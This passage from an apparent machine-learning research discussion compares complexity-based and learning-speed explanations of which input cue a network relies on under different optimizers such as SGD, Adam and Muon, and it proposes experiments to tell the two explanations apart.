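The two columns agree in every row, even the last, where the intervention changed only the learning speed. For a linear model, any fixed choice of step sizes has a matching penalty that predicts the same outcome. A complexity explanation can therefore always match the outcome if its penalty may be chosen after the optimizer is known. But it is then no longer compatible with the claim that the course of training makes no difference, because the optimizer's step sizes determine its measure of simplicity.

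The objection holds only if those who favor the complexity explanation fix their measure of complexity beforehand. Parameter-space volume and description length do not depend on the optimizer, so the results with Adam and Muon count against both as complete explanations of which cue a network uses. The results do not rule out weight norm if the norm may vary with the optimizer. To test this, an experimenter could train one network to rely on each cue, compute the norm associated with each optimizer for both networks, and check whether ordinary training with that optimizer leads to reliance on the cue whose network has the smaller norm.

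A temporary intervention would be more decisive. Suppose that, in the linear model, the steps for w₁ are a tenth of the normal size until the margin reaches 5, and normal after that. Once the steps return to normal, the implicit penalty is the ordinary one, which favours cue 1 by four to one. But cue 2 stays ahead for about another 1,000 units of time, although the slow phase lasted only 109. An experimenter could do the same with a real network by training with Muon first and SGD afterwards, or the reverse, and continuing long enough to see whether the network switches cues.

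Comparing networks at the same training loss addresses a different concern, that one network has merely progressed further than the other. Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues matched the loss in their staircase experiment, and the learning-rate study came close by training its networks to perfect training accuracy. The logit penalty makes matching harder because it stops the margins from growing. With λ = 0.01, the cross-entropy part of the loss cannot go below about 0.034 without raising the total. The fair comparison is with the ordinary network when it reaches the same cross-entropy.

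Most importantly, these studies lack separate learning curves for each cue. An optimizer that makes a network follow a different cue supports the speed explanation only if it also reverses which cue the network learns faster, or at least narrows the gap in learning speed. Dragutinović and colleagues came close to providing this evidence when they kept Muon but made the weights learn in sequence. This helped the network find the structure the tasks shared, whereas presenting the data in sequence did not.

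Their pixel task would suit the full experiment. For each optimizer and pixel brightness, one would train on the digits alone and on the pixels alone, counting the steps each takes to reach a set accuracy, then train on both cues and compare the resulting networks on the conflict test at equal loss. If speed determines which cue a network uses, networks trained with each optimizer should switch from digit to pixel at about the brightness where that optimizer takes the same number of steps to learn either cue alone. That brightness should differ between SGD and Muon.
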